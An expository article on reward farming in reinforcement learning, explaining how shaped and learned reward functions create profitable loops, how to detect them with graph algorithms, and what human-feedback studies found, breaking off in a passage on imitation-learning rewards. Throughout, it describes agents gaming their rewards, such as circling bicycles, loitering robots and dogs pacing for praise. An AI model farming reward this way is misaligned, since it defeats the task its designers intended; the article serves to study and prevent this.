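# Preventing reward farming through loops in learned reward functions

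## Background: rewards for transitions and how reward functions are learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. The rewards stand in for a task that somebody wants done. Reward farming is collecting reward by repeating behaviour that does not advance that task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cites the standard early example, in which an agent riding a bicycle earned reward for progress and rode in circles.

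In many current systems, developers fit the reward function to data such as human ratings, comparisons or demonstrations instead of writing it as a formula. This learned reward function can reward an agent for going in loops, even though no one intended it to.

### A track with four cells

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto describe in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. For example, an agent might move along a track of four cells, where it starts in cell 1 and cell 4 is the finish. The state is the cell the agent occupies. The agent has two actions, left and right, and moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it was. A transition is one step from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s'.

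Every move on this track succeeds, but in general a Markov decision process gives each possible next state a probability that depends only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

The reward function R(s, a, s') attaches a number to each transition. Let it be 1 for entering cell 4 and 0 for everything else. A run through the process is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, later ones weighted down:

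G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes straight to the finish gets a return of 0.81, because the single reward arrives on the third step. Wasting two moves lowers this to about 0.66. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Here the optimal policy is to go right in every state.

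Without discounting (γ = 1), the same reward function does not favor a quick escape over a slow one. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot earns 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, and it shows no improvement. Every run that escapes has a return of exactly 1, however long it takes. A common remedy is to give a reward of −1 for every step before the exit.

Discounting also keeps the sum of an endless series of rewards finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and infinite at γ = 1.

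Language models fit the same scheme. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, and the sum of rewards stays finite because every response has a finite length.

### Why designers pay for progress

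A reward given only at the finish defines the task clearly but gives the agent little to learn from. An agent that chooses left or right at random takes 12 moves on average to reach the end of the four-cell track. On a track of 100 cells the average is 9,900 moves, and every reward before the first success is 0. The problem is worse in reasoning tasks, where, as Yang and colleagues point out, the probability of finding a correct solution by chance shrinks exponentially with the number of steps in it. Even after a success, the agent has to work out which of its actions contributed to it. Bahrpeyma gives the example of a robot that registers success only after it has reached for an object, grasped it and put it in place.

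So designers add intermediate rewards. The base reward R defines the task, and a shaping reward F is added to it to guide learning. The agent trains on R + F, but, as Bahrpeyma stresses, its performance is still measured by R alone. Any difference between the behavior rewarded under R + F and the behavior rewarded under R is therefore a defect of the shaping.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) compares several rewards for simulated robot manipulation tasks. The sparse reward is 1 for moving into a goal state and 0 otherwise. The dense reward, used for a set of kitchen tasks, is the negative sum of the distances from the gripper to the object's handle and from the object to its target, so it increases as either distance shrinks. According to the paper, hand-made dense rewards like this risk a sub-optimal policy. *LaGEA* (2025), another method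 for robot manipulation, supplements a sparse task reward with a dense signal from a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. Because that signal can outweigh the task reward, the method applies it only on failures and fades it out as the agent improves.

Sutton and Barto argue against rewarding subgoals. They say a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when that loses the game. In their view, prior knowledge about how to win should go elsewhere, for instance in the agent's initial policy.

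In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), following this advice slowed learning but did not reduce final performance. An agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation, either with a sparse reward of only −1 per step and 100 at the target or with a dense reward. This is a single comparison on one type of crystal, with five training runs per reward, and the agent evidently could find the target by exploring. If an agent can't, it may learn nothing from a sparse reward.

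### Whether finishing stops the income

Suppose we add a shaping reward F to the track that gives 0.5 for every step to the right and nothing for a step to the left. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the finish returns 0.5 + 0.45 + 1.215, or about 2.17. Pacing back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever earns 0.5 on every second step and returns about 2.63, so the optimal policy under R + F never finishes.

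Heavier discounting reverses the order. At γ = 0.5 the direct run is worth about 1.13 and the pacing 0.67.

The result also depends on what happens in cell 4. So far it has been an absorbing state, which means that the episode ends there and the agent receives no further reward. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) note in *Calculus on MDPs* that such an ending is easy to model as a state whose only transition leads back to itself. That transition must have a reward of 0 for the return to be correct. A task with endings like this is called episodic, while a continuing task has no ending and the agent keeps receiving rewards for as long as it runs.

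Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, turn one kind of task into the other with a small change: a move into the goal takes the agent back to the start, and its rewards go on accumulating. Do this to the track and leave every reward as it was. At γ = 0.9 the agent that keeps finishing now collects its 2.17 again and again, every three steps, for a total of about 7.99. Pacing is still worth 2.63. Finishing wins easily, because it no longer cuts off the income. (It would lose again if the pacing paid enough per step.)

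Adding the same constant c to every reward in a continuing task raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ), so the differences between policies stay the same. In an episodic task, a uniform bonus can change which policy is best. If the episodic track keeps only its base reward and every transition before the finish earns an extra 0.2, the direct run is worth 1.35 and wandering forever is worth 2. The agent then does better by avoiding the finish, even though the bonus doesn't favour any move over another. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions generated by language models, warns that repeated per-step bonuses in tasks that end can favour longer trajectories or a delayed finish. A bonus given once per milestone can't accumulate in this way, though it may still change which trajectory is best.

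### Fitting a reward function to judgements

In these examples, a person chose the rewards and could check them. When a reward function is learned, developers get the rewards by fitting the function to data, and they use several kinds of data to do this.

The most direct kind of feedback is a human rating of the agent's actions. In Knox and Stone's experiments, a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for +1 and another for −1. The program spreads each press over the last few actions, to allow for human reaction time, and fits a model that predicts the rating from the state and the action. That model serves as the reward function. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated ratings of whole segments of behaviour, from 1 to 10, and fits the rewards so that their sum over a segment is close to its rating. Taken literally, this means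 a perfect fit would give every rated segment a total reward of at least 1, including a segment that ends where it began.

Comparisons ask for less, only which of two trajectories is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long. Write r̂ for the learned reward and Σr̂ for its sum over a clip. The model assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

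exp(Σ₁r̂) / (exp(Σ₁r̂) + exp(Σ₂r̂))

and training adjusts r̂ until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

Demonstrations are examples of the task done well, and inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best available. Metz and colleagues use a simpler method, treating each demonstration as a trajectory that is better than random behaviour. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons between arbitrary trajectories narrow down the reward function strictly more than demonstrations do, because a demonstration ranks only trajectories that share its starting state.

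For language models, the data are often labels on reasoning steps. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, and in the version that *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) adopts, the score is the probability that the step is correct. Other researchers use the same name for a model that instead estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from the current point. Labels for either kind of model take a lot of work to produce. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that developers need reliable judgements for every step and first have to decide what counts as a step. According to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the labels come from human annotators, automated judges, or rollouts, in which a model completes the solution many times from a given step.

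Robots can also learn from a progress model, which estimates how far a task has advanced from camera images or video. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tests several methods, including a closely related one that gives a vision-language model a task description and pairs of images, then fits a reward model to the vision-language model's preferences between the images.

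All these methods fit rewards to local judgements about an action, a short clip, a step or an image. They don't account for the sum of the rewards around a loop unless the data happen to include a judgement that bears on it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* makes a related criticism of ordinary process reward models, which classify each step without modelling how neighbouring steps depend on one another.

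Comparisons between equally long clips cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward for every transition. Suppose judges watch two-step clips from the track. They prefer right-right to right-left, and right-left to bumping twice against the wall at cell 1. A reward of 0.5 for each step right and 0 for everything else fits these preferences. So does a reward of 0.25 for each step right and −0.25 for everything else. The second function is the first minus 0.25 on every transition, and this difference cancels out of the formula because the clips are equally long. Both functions predict every choice with the same probability, so no number of such comparisons can distinguish them. But an agent pacing between cells 1 and 2 gains 0.5 per lap under the first function and nothing under the second.

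Christiano and colleagues note that "the position of the rewards is underdetermined", and they shift the learned rewards to an average of zero. They set this level by convention, without regard to how much reward an agent then gets from repeating any loop.

Better data can help. Asking a judge to compare a whole run containing a detour with a whole run without one provides information about the loop. But a learned reward function covers far more loops than anyone could show to a judge. The alternative is to constrain the function itself, for example by deriving every reward from a potential, a number assigned to each state, so that the rewards around a loop can't add up to a gain, whatever the data. Any such constraint also rules out some reward functions that a designer might have good reason to want. Which constraints prevent an agent from gaining reward by repeating loops, and which useful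 reward functions do they exclude?

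## Profitable loops: definition, detection and hard cases

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal, and riding away from it carried no penalty. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The reward function rewarded this behaviour, according to a passage from their paper quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

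On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer to a distant goal on one half of the lap and about 40 metres farther away on the other. The agent earned reward for getting closer and lost none for moving away. In the version Parr (2024) gives in *Shaping*, the agent instead gets a bonus for balancing, and it circles because turning towards the goal might make it fall. In both versions, the agent earns reward on each lap and ends up where it started.

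A loop is a sequence of transitions that returns to its starting state, so the agent can repeat it. A profitable loop is one whose rewards sum to more than zero (Knox and Stone call it a positive circuit). The sum is undiscounted, even for agents that discount.

### Four states in a ring

A small example, with numbers adapted from Klassen, shows how much reward such a loop can yield. States 1 to 4 form a ring. The only way out is from state 4 to the goal, which gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. Every move around the ring gives a reward of −1. To encourage progress towards the exit, the designer adds a bonus of 3 to the moves 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4, but not to 4→1.

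One lap therefore earns 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5. Going straight from state 1 to the goal earns 106. Without discounting (γ = 1), an agent that first completes k laps earns 106 + 5k, so it can always do better by adding another lap, and an agent that never leaves the loop has an infinite return. Raising the goal reward doesn't help, because even if it were a million, the total reward from looping would exceed it after 200,000 laps.

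A time limit doesn't remove the incentive to loop either, because the agent still earns the most by finishing the task as late as it can. With a limit of 200 steps, the best plan is to complete 49 laps and then use the last four steps to leave the loop and finish, for a total reward of 351.

Discounting can make leaving at once the better choice. Suppose the agent is in state 4. The discounted reward from one lap is

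L = −1 + 2γ + 2γ² + 2γ³

After four steps the agent is back in state 4 and faces the same future as before, now weighted by γ⁴. The value V of looping forever therefore satisfies V = L + γ⁴V, which gives

V = L / (1 − γ⁴)

At γ = 0.99 this is about 124, so looping beats the prize of 100. At γ = 0.98 it is about 61, so the agent should leave. The better choice changes at a γ between 0.987 and 0.988. By the same comparison, a single extra lap is worthwhile if L exceeds (1 − γ⁴) × 100, which is what the agent loses by collecting the prize four steps later.

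For a loop of any length k, the denominator becomes 1 − γᵏ. The pacing on the four-cell track fits this formula with k = 2, giving 0.5/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.63. *Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards* (Bertram, Yang and Wei, 2018) proves a version of the formula for processes with deterministic transitions and a single rewarded state. If that state gives a reward of r and the shortest loop through it has φ steps, its value is r/(1 − γ^φ). A state d steps away is worth γᵈ times as much.

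### Why the definition ignores discounting

The discounted reward from a lap depends on where the lap starts. From state 1 of the ring it is 2 + 2γ + 2γ² − γ³, which is more than L because the move with reward −1 comes last. The undiscounted sum is 5 from every starting state.

The plain sum also tells us something exact about an agent that discounts. Let V(s) be the value of state s to an agent that keeps looping, so that V(s) = r + γV(s') for each transition in the loop. If we add up these equations, every state's value appears once on the left and once, multiplied by γ, on the right. Hence

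sum of rewards = (1 − γ) × sum of values

For any γ below 1, a loop is profitable exactly when its states have a positive average value for an agent that keeps looping. That average equals the mean reward per step divided by 1 − γ. The ring earns 5/4 = 1.25 per step, so at γ = 0.99 its states are worth 125 on average. The average is 100 at γ = 0.9875, close to the value of γ at which the agent in state 4 changes its choice.

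In Klassen's own example, the four states are in a row, and the agent can step back for a reward of −1. The profitable loop is one step forward and one step back, which gains 1 every two steps, or 0.5 per step. From state 4, looping is worth more than the prize only when γ is above about 0.995.

### Finding loops in a known graph

If a designer knows every state and transition, and every move has a certain outcome, the process is a directed graph with a reward on each edge. A search for loops with positive total reward only needs to check simple loops, which visit each of their states once. Any other loop splits into simple loops, and if its total reward is positive, at least one of those simple loops also has a positive total. But there may be too many simple loops to list. Ten states that all lead to one another contain more than 1.1 million of them.

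The Bellman–Ford algorithm avoids the listing. It finds cheapest paths in graphs where some costs may be negative, so the designer first changes the sign of every reward. A reward of 2 becomes a cost of −2, and a profitable loop becomes a loop with a negative total cost. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Set the estimated cost of reaching the starting state to 0 and that of every other state to infinity.
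2. Go through all the edges. If an edge gives a cheaper way to reach the state it leads to, lower that state's estimate. With n states, repeat this pass n − 1 times.
3. Make one more pass. If any estimate still drops, the graph contains a profitable loop, and tracing the path backwards leads to it.

This is because a path without repeated states has at most n − 1 edges, so without profitable loops the estimates would settle within n − 1 passes. In the ring, if each pass takes the edges in order, the first pass lowers the cost of reaching state 4 to −6 and the cost of returning to state 1 to −5. Each further pass lowers every estimate by another 5, so they never settle.

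When the estimates settle, their final values prove that the agent can reach no profitable loop. Each edge's reward is then at most the drop in the estimate from the edge's start to its end. These drops sum to zero around a loop, so the loop's total reward is at most zero. To check the whole graph, including loops that the agent can't reach from its usual start, the designer begins with every estimate set to 0.

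Bellman–Ford's running time grows with the number of states times the number of edges. Newer methods are much faster on large graphs. *Faster Negative-Weight Shortest Paths and Directed Low-Diameter Decompositions* (2025) gives a randomized algorithm that runs in time nearly proportional to the size of the graph and outputs a negative loop if one exists.

These methods find a profitable loop, but not necessarily the one an agent would choose. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that when transitions are deterministic, any policy that always takes the same action in the same state ends up going round a loop, and some simple loop achieves the best possible average reward. *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Detrerminstic MDPs* (2013) notes that as the discount factor approaches 1, the optimal loop becomes the one with the highest average reward per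 step. An agent with a discount factor close enough to 1 would therefore prefer the ring, which earns 5 in four steps, to a loop that earns 8 in ten.

Karp's algorithm finds this highest average directly. Let H_k(v) be the largest total reward on any route of exactly k steps from a fixed start to state v, or minus infinity if no such route exists. With n states, the best mean reward per step is

max over v of min over k < n of (H_n(v) − H_k(v)) / (n − k)

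A route of n steps through n states must visit some state twice, so it contains a loop. In the ring without its exit, n is 4 and the only four-step route from state 1 returns to state 1 with a reward of 5. The formula gives (5 − 0)/4 = 1.25. A positive result means at least one loop is profitable.

The result is also the smallest extra penalty per step that would remove all profitable loops. Subtracting another 1.25 for every move reduces the net reward for a lap of the ring to zero. However, the penalty also applies to useful moves, and if the agent can end the episode by failing, it has more reason to fail early.

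Policy iteration, a standard planning method that improves a policy step by step, can also find the best loop, but it may be slow. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proved that the number of steps it needs is not bounded by any polynomial in the size of the problem, even when every move has only one possible outcome.

These methods all require a graph small enough to write down. Agents that act on camera images or play video games usually have no such graph, so developers look for signs of repetition instead. *PokeRL* (2026) describes an agent for the game *Pokémon Red* that gets a small penalty for visiting a tile more than three times in an episode and a larger one for more than five visits. The system also searches the last 20 actions for patterns such as two alternating buttons, and penalizes repeated returns to within a small radius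 of an earlier position.

These checks detect repetition but not whether it is profitable. They would miss a long profitable loop that visits each tile only a few times, and they penalize an agent that has good reason to walk back through the same corridor. The penalty also depends on how often the agent has visited a location, so unless the state includes those counts, the reward for a transition is no longer a function of the state and action.

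### Random transitions

When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, an agent may be unable to follow a given loop reliably. It can still farm reward if it can stay within some set of states and earn a positive reward on average.

An end component is a set of states, with one or more permitted actions in each, such that no permitted action can take the agent out of the set and the agent can get from any state in it to any other. Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2018) show in *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* that some policy makes the total reward in an end component grow without limit, with probability 1, exactly when the highest average reward per step in the component is positive. Linear programming can calculate that average in polynomial time.

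Suppose every attempt to move forward from states 1, 2 and 3 of the ring fails half the time. After a failure, the agent stays where it is, loses 1 and gets no bonus. On average, each move takes two attempts and gains 1, from one failure at −1 and one success at +2. Including the return from state 4, which always succeeds, a lap takes seven steps and gains 2 on average. A lap with six failures loses 1, but an agent that keeps going still accumulates reward without limit.

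*The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Guillot and Stauffer, 2017) generalizes the loop to a "transition cycle", which assigns a frequency to each action so that the agent enters every state as often as it leaves it. In the unreliable ring, two attempts in each of states 1, 2 and 3 and one move from state 4 form a transition cycle with an expected total of 2. If every action has only one possible outcome, transition cycles reduce to ordinary loops and combinations of them. A linear program can check whether a profitable transition cycle exists.

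Suppose forward moves are reliable again, except that the agent falls with probability p on the move from 4 to 1, which ends the episode. The ring is no longer an end component, because the agent can't be certain of staying in it. Starting in state 4 with γ = 1, the expected total reward from looping is (5 − 6p)/p. At p = 1% this is 494, and the agent should still keep looping. At p = 5% it is 94, slightly less than the prize. A test for unlimited reward can therefore find nothing even when the agent does best to loop until it falls.

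An average of exactly zero can still let an agent collect as much reward as it likes. Suppose the agent can bet on a fair coin, winning or losing 1 and returning to the same state each time. Winning is a profitable loop in the graph, but the agent can't choose to win. Baier and colleagues call components like this "gambling". With no discounting and no time limit, the agent can bet until it is ahead by any chosen amount, such as 1,000, and then go to the goal. This works with probability 1, but the agent must remember its running total, which can fall arbitrarily low, so no policy with finite memory is enough.

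The strategy also takes infinitely many bets on average. Guillot and Stauffer exclude it by considering only policies that reach the target in a finite expected number of steps. Under such policies, a fair bet gains nothing on average. So for agents with limited memory and time, the sign of a profitable loop is a positive average gain.

### Standing still

Bertram and colleagues count an action that leaves the state unchanged as a loop of length 1, so any positive reward for staying put creates a profitable loop. A reward of 0.1 per step, collected indefinitely, is worth 10 at γ = 0.99. Rewards for being near a target or holding an object can easily have this effect. Parr describes a football-playing robot that gets a bonus for touching the ball and "vibrates" against it without ever trying to score.

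*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin et al., 2026) tested both ways of rewarding progress on agents that answer questions by inspecting series of images. A program checks which of a task's subgoals the agent has met, and progress is roughly the share met so far. A cumulative reward gives the agent its current progress at every step, while an incremental reward gives only the change in progress. With five equal subgoals and 20 steps, meeting one subgoal on step 3 and keeping it earns 18 × 0.2 = 3.6 under the cumulative reward and 0.2 under the incremental one.

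Agents trained with the incremental reward fully completed 3.2 percentage points more of the tasks. The difference is modest, probably in part because the step limit caps what an agent can earn by waiting. The incentive to wait would be stronger in a task where giving the answer ends the episode. An agent that has met four of five subgoals would earn 0.8 for each idle step and 1 for the final answer, so two idle steps would be worth more than finishing.

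### Harmless loops and wanted loops

The ring at γ = 0.98 contains a profitable loop that an optimal agent ignores. On the four-cell track with a return to the start, pacing was also profitable, but finishing repeatedly earned three times as much. A profitable loop is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the best policy farms reward.

Leaving such a loop in place is still risky. Whether it is harmless depends on the size of the prize and on γ, which developers often adjust for other reasons. In the ring, changing γ from 0.98 to 0.99 is enough to reverse the result. The comparison also assumes that the agent knows about the prize. Early in training, the agent may have found the loop but not the goal, and then it compares the loop's 61 with whatever else it has found, which may be nothing.

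In other tasks, going round is the whole point. A robot that patrols a building should earn reward on every round. Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of benchmark tasks, includes one in which the agent has to circle around a central point. Its reward is

R = (xv − yu) / (r_agent × (1 + |r_agent − r_circle|))

Here x and y are the agent's coordinates, u and v are its velocities along them, r_agent is its distance from the centre and r_circle is the circle's radius. The reward is highest when the agent moves fast along the circle's edge, and negative when it moves the other way. Every lap in the right direction is a profitable loop, and the designers want as many as possible.

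The racing task in *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (2019) lies somewhere in between. The agent must complete one lap of a circuit without crashing. It earns reward for distance along the course, a total of 1,250 points per lap, and loses 200 points for a collision. A second lap would earn as much as the first, but each episode lasts only 200 steps, about the length of one lap. With longer episodes, the agent could earn reward for laps that the task doesn't call for.

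Calculations on the rewards can't separate these cases, because whether a loop counts as reward farming depends partly on what the designer intended. Whether it is profitable depends only on the reward function and the possible transitions. An algorithm can therefore list suspicious loops, but a person has to decide which of them belong to the task.

The decision is easier if the designer has written the base reward R and the shaping reward F separately. Since F is meant only to guide learning, a profitable loop in F alone is suspect even in a patrolling task. This test is stricter than it needs to be. If the bonus in the ring were 1, F would still sum to 3 per lap, but the penalties for the four moves would total 4, so the agent would lose reward by looping. The test also often can't be applied to learned reward functions, because a function fitted to ratings or comparisons of whole behaviour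 isn't divided into R and F.

### Repetition in which no state recurs

Randløv and Alstrøm's agent probably never completed a loop in the strict sense, because the definition requires a return to the same state. The state of a moving bicycle includes its position and lean, which vary continuously and would hardly ever return to exactly the same values. The agent did repeat its behaviour closely enough to keep earning reward.

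Adding a step counter to the state in the ring seems harmless but has the same effect. The states become "state 1 at step 0", "state 2 at step 1" and so on, so none can occur twice. Bellman–Ford would find no profitable loops, although the agent still gains 5 every four moves.

The designer can drop the counter before searching for loops, because neither the rewards nor the available moves depend on it. For the bicycle, the designer would have to treat nearby positions and angles as the same state, much as *PokeRL* does with its small radius. But merging too many states creates false alarms. If we merge cells 1, 2 and 3 of the four-cell track, which gives a bonus of 0.5 for each step right, then a step from cell 1 to cell 2 looks like a loop with a reward of 0.5. But the agent can take only two such steps in a row before it has to turn back or leave the merged state.

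Another option is to measure the long-run average reward, which is 1.25 per step in the ring with or without the counter. But an agent that steadily does new and useful work can have the same average. The problem of states that never repeat is most severe for language models, because every new token lengthens the text, even when the model is repeating itself.

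## How learned reward functions come to pay for loops

In the ring, a designer wrote the bonus that made going round worthwhile. A reward function that developers fit to live feedback, demonstrations or comparisons can also reward going round a loop, even though nobody wrote such a bonus.

### Trainers who praise more than they punish

The oldest evidence comes from experiments of the late 2000s and early 2010s in which people trained agents by hand. Knox and Stone review one by Thomaz and Breazeal, in which 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of the session, when the agent was at its worst. They then examined the records of 46 other trainers, 27 who had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 who had taught a simulated car to reach the top of a hill by driving back and forth. All but one gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the exception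 gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines in a game, yet their trainers gave more reward than punishment.

The 19 people in the car task had each trained an agent that considered only the immediate reward (γ = 0). Knox and Stone kept each person's learned reward model fixed and trained new agents on it, with discount factors from 0 to 1. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the top within the 400-step limit. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the models led to the same result.

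With all 19 models, the agents collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they were not failing to learn. Many drove well at first and got worse with more training. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and each was repeating roughly the same circuit.

The trainers in this test had only seen an agent with γ = 0, which is a weakness because people may adapt their feedback to the agent they are training. In a follow-up experiment, people recruited online used praise and punishment keys to train a simulated robot to find water on a 30-cell grid, where the shortest route takes 19 moves. Each person's robot kept the same discount factor throughout. Success fell steadily as γ rose from 0 to 1. Each group had only seven to ten people, but the difference in success between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was much larger than chance would explain.

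Because the grid has separate states, Knox and Stone could search each learned reward function for profitable loops. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 functions (83%). Half of the trainers who punished more than they praised still created a profitable loop. In the seven functions without one, the trainer's total praise was less than 0.63 times the total punishment.

Some trainers did adjust. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than praise. One trainer, whose robot used γ = 0.9, reported that after praise "there is not much response in the robot" and that only the punishment key worked.

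### Praise as a signal

A trainer can create a loop that earns net positive reward without any bias towards praise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues asked people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house and stay out of the garden in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). The yard is a three-by-three grid of tiles. The path runs up the left side and along the top to the house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles are garden.

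Suppose a trainer gives a dog +1 point for every right step and −1 for every wrong one. The dog goes up, up, right, down, down and left, which brings it back to the start. The first three steps are right because they follow the path. The two steps down are wrong because they take the dog into the garden and further through it. The last step is right because it leaves the garden. The dog therefore gains 4 − 2 = 2 points on every lap. The trainer deducts only 1 point for each wrong step, even though the two together put the dog in a place where the quickest way out of the garden leads back to the start.

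In the first experiment, 39 people judged every possible step in the yard, one at a time, each taken by a different dog. They used a scale from −1 for a mild shock to +1 for a few treats. Their feedback for the six steps of this loop added up to 1.20 on average. Their feedback across all the steps averaged close to zero, so a general tendency to praise cannot explain the loop's positive total.

Of the 39 people, 36 created at least one loop that gave the dog a net positive reward. To avoid relying on an arbitrary scale, Ho and colleagues had also asked people which mixtures of scolding, praise, shocks and treats a dog would welcome, and they used each person's answers to judge the longer loops. Fifteen participants roughly followed the right-or-wrong pattern. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could get praise by pacing up and down the path.

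These people never saw a dog exploit their feedback. In a later experiment, 180 others each trained a single dog over ten rounds and could watch how it responded. Some dogs ran algorithms that maximize total reward, while the rest ran algorithms that treat feedback as evidence of which action the trainer wants in each state. Only the dogs that inferred the wanted action learned the whole task. The reward-maximizing dogs learned to stay on the path but kept collecting praise there instead of entering the house.

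The trainers did not cut the rewards that these dogs were exploiting. They even gave slightly larger rewards to reward-maximizing dogs that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error. A simulated trainer taught the task to every algorithm by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing steps backward.

People do withdraw praise as a dog improves, but slowly. In another experiment, the dog performed perfectly for seven straight days and then walked the six-step loop. By then the average total reward for the loop was no longer clearly above zero, though people still praised individual steps along the path. Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate which actions are right, rather than as amounts for the learner to add up.

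### Heavy discounting, or carrying on after the goal

If feedback marks right actions, an agent can take the action with the highest predicted feedback and ignore the future, as it does when the discount factor γ is 0. Heavy discounting of this kind is one of Knox and Stone's two remedies. Earlier researchers had already discounted heavily when training agents on human feedback, apparently without remarking on it. They often chose discount factors such as 0.7 or 0.75, while values below 0.9 are rare elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

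Heavy discounting requires more guidance from the trainer. The learned function specifies which move to make in each state but not the goal of those moves, so the agent can't find a better route than the one its trainer had in mind. Heavy discounting also doesn't protect against feedback that is wrong from one step to the next. For example, if a trainer praises a dog equally for every step onto the path, the dog has no reason to walk forward instead of back, even at γ = 0.

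The other remedy is to treat the task as continuing, like the version of the four-cell track with a return to the start. Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 people. The success rate was about the same at every discount factor below 1, and highest at γ = 0.99. Trainers who gave more praise no longer had worse agents.

As on the track, finishing no longer ends the reward. If a trainer gives about the same praise for every right move, the circuit from the start to the goal and back yields the most reward per step, because any other loop includes at least one move that is not right. But all the other loops with net positive reward still exist, and if a trainer praised one stretch of the route much more generously than the rest, a loop within that stretch could yield more per step than the full circuit.

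Agents trained in this way also learned something about the goal itself. Knox and Stone blocked the successfully trained robots' best route two cells before the water. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 robots found another way, while none of those with γ below 0.9 did.

But the continuing version worked well only for a robot that could plan thoroughly. The robot in this experiment recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone also tried a robot that planned only from its current position. It took an average of 272 moves to first reach the water, compared with 93 for the thorough planner. Cells it had not yet considered kept their initial value of 0, so the cells where it had already received praise looked better, and it stayed near them. In the hill task, the car took 153 fewer steps per episode with the continuing version at γ = 0.99,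 but it still did much worse than with heavier discounting.

In an earlier conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone had suspected that γ = 0 would generally be best for tasks that end. After the experiments on continuing tasks, they recommended heavy discounting for practical use at the time, and continuing tasks with little discounting for research into more capable agents.

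Better planning can also lead to worse results. In one version of the grid task, Knox and Stone added a pit closer to the start than the water, and both the pit and the water ended the episode. At γ = 0.99, the robot with the weaker planning method reached the water more often than the one that planned thoroughly. They suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find loops that accumulate reward, and they write that "failing to achieve an undesirable objective can be better than achieving it". The result is tentative because each group had only about 15 people, but it is consistent with the car agents that got worse with more training.

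### Imitation rewards with a fixed sign

On the four-cell track, subtracting a constant from every reward was enough to stop a loop from paying, so it matters where zero lies on the reward scale. Some methods of learning from demonstrations fix the sign of every reward before they have any data. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from the agent's, and the agent earns more for transitions that look like the expert's. Let D be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the expert. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, examine three common ways of turning D into a reward. With natural logarithms, they give these values:

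| Reward formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Possible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | never negative |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | never positive |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |

The trouble with −log(1 − D) shows up in an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent does the same but first goes back once, from state 2 to state 1. A fully trained classifier would arrive at these rewards:

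- The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's transitions and half of the agent's. D is 1/2, and the reward is about 0.69.
- The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's transitions and a quarter of the agent's. D is 2/3, and the reward is about 1.10.
- The step from 2 back to 1 never occurs in the demonstration. D is 0, and so is the reward.

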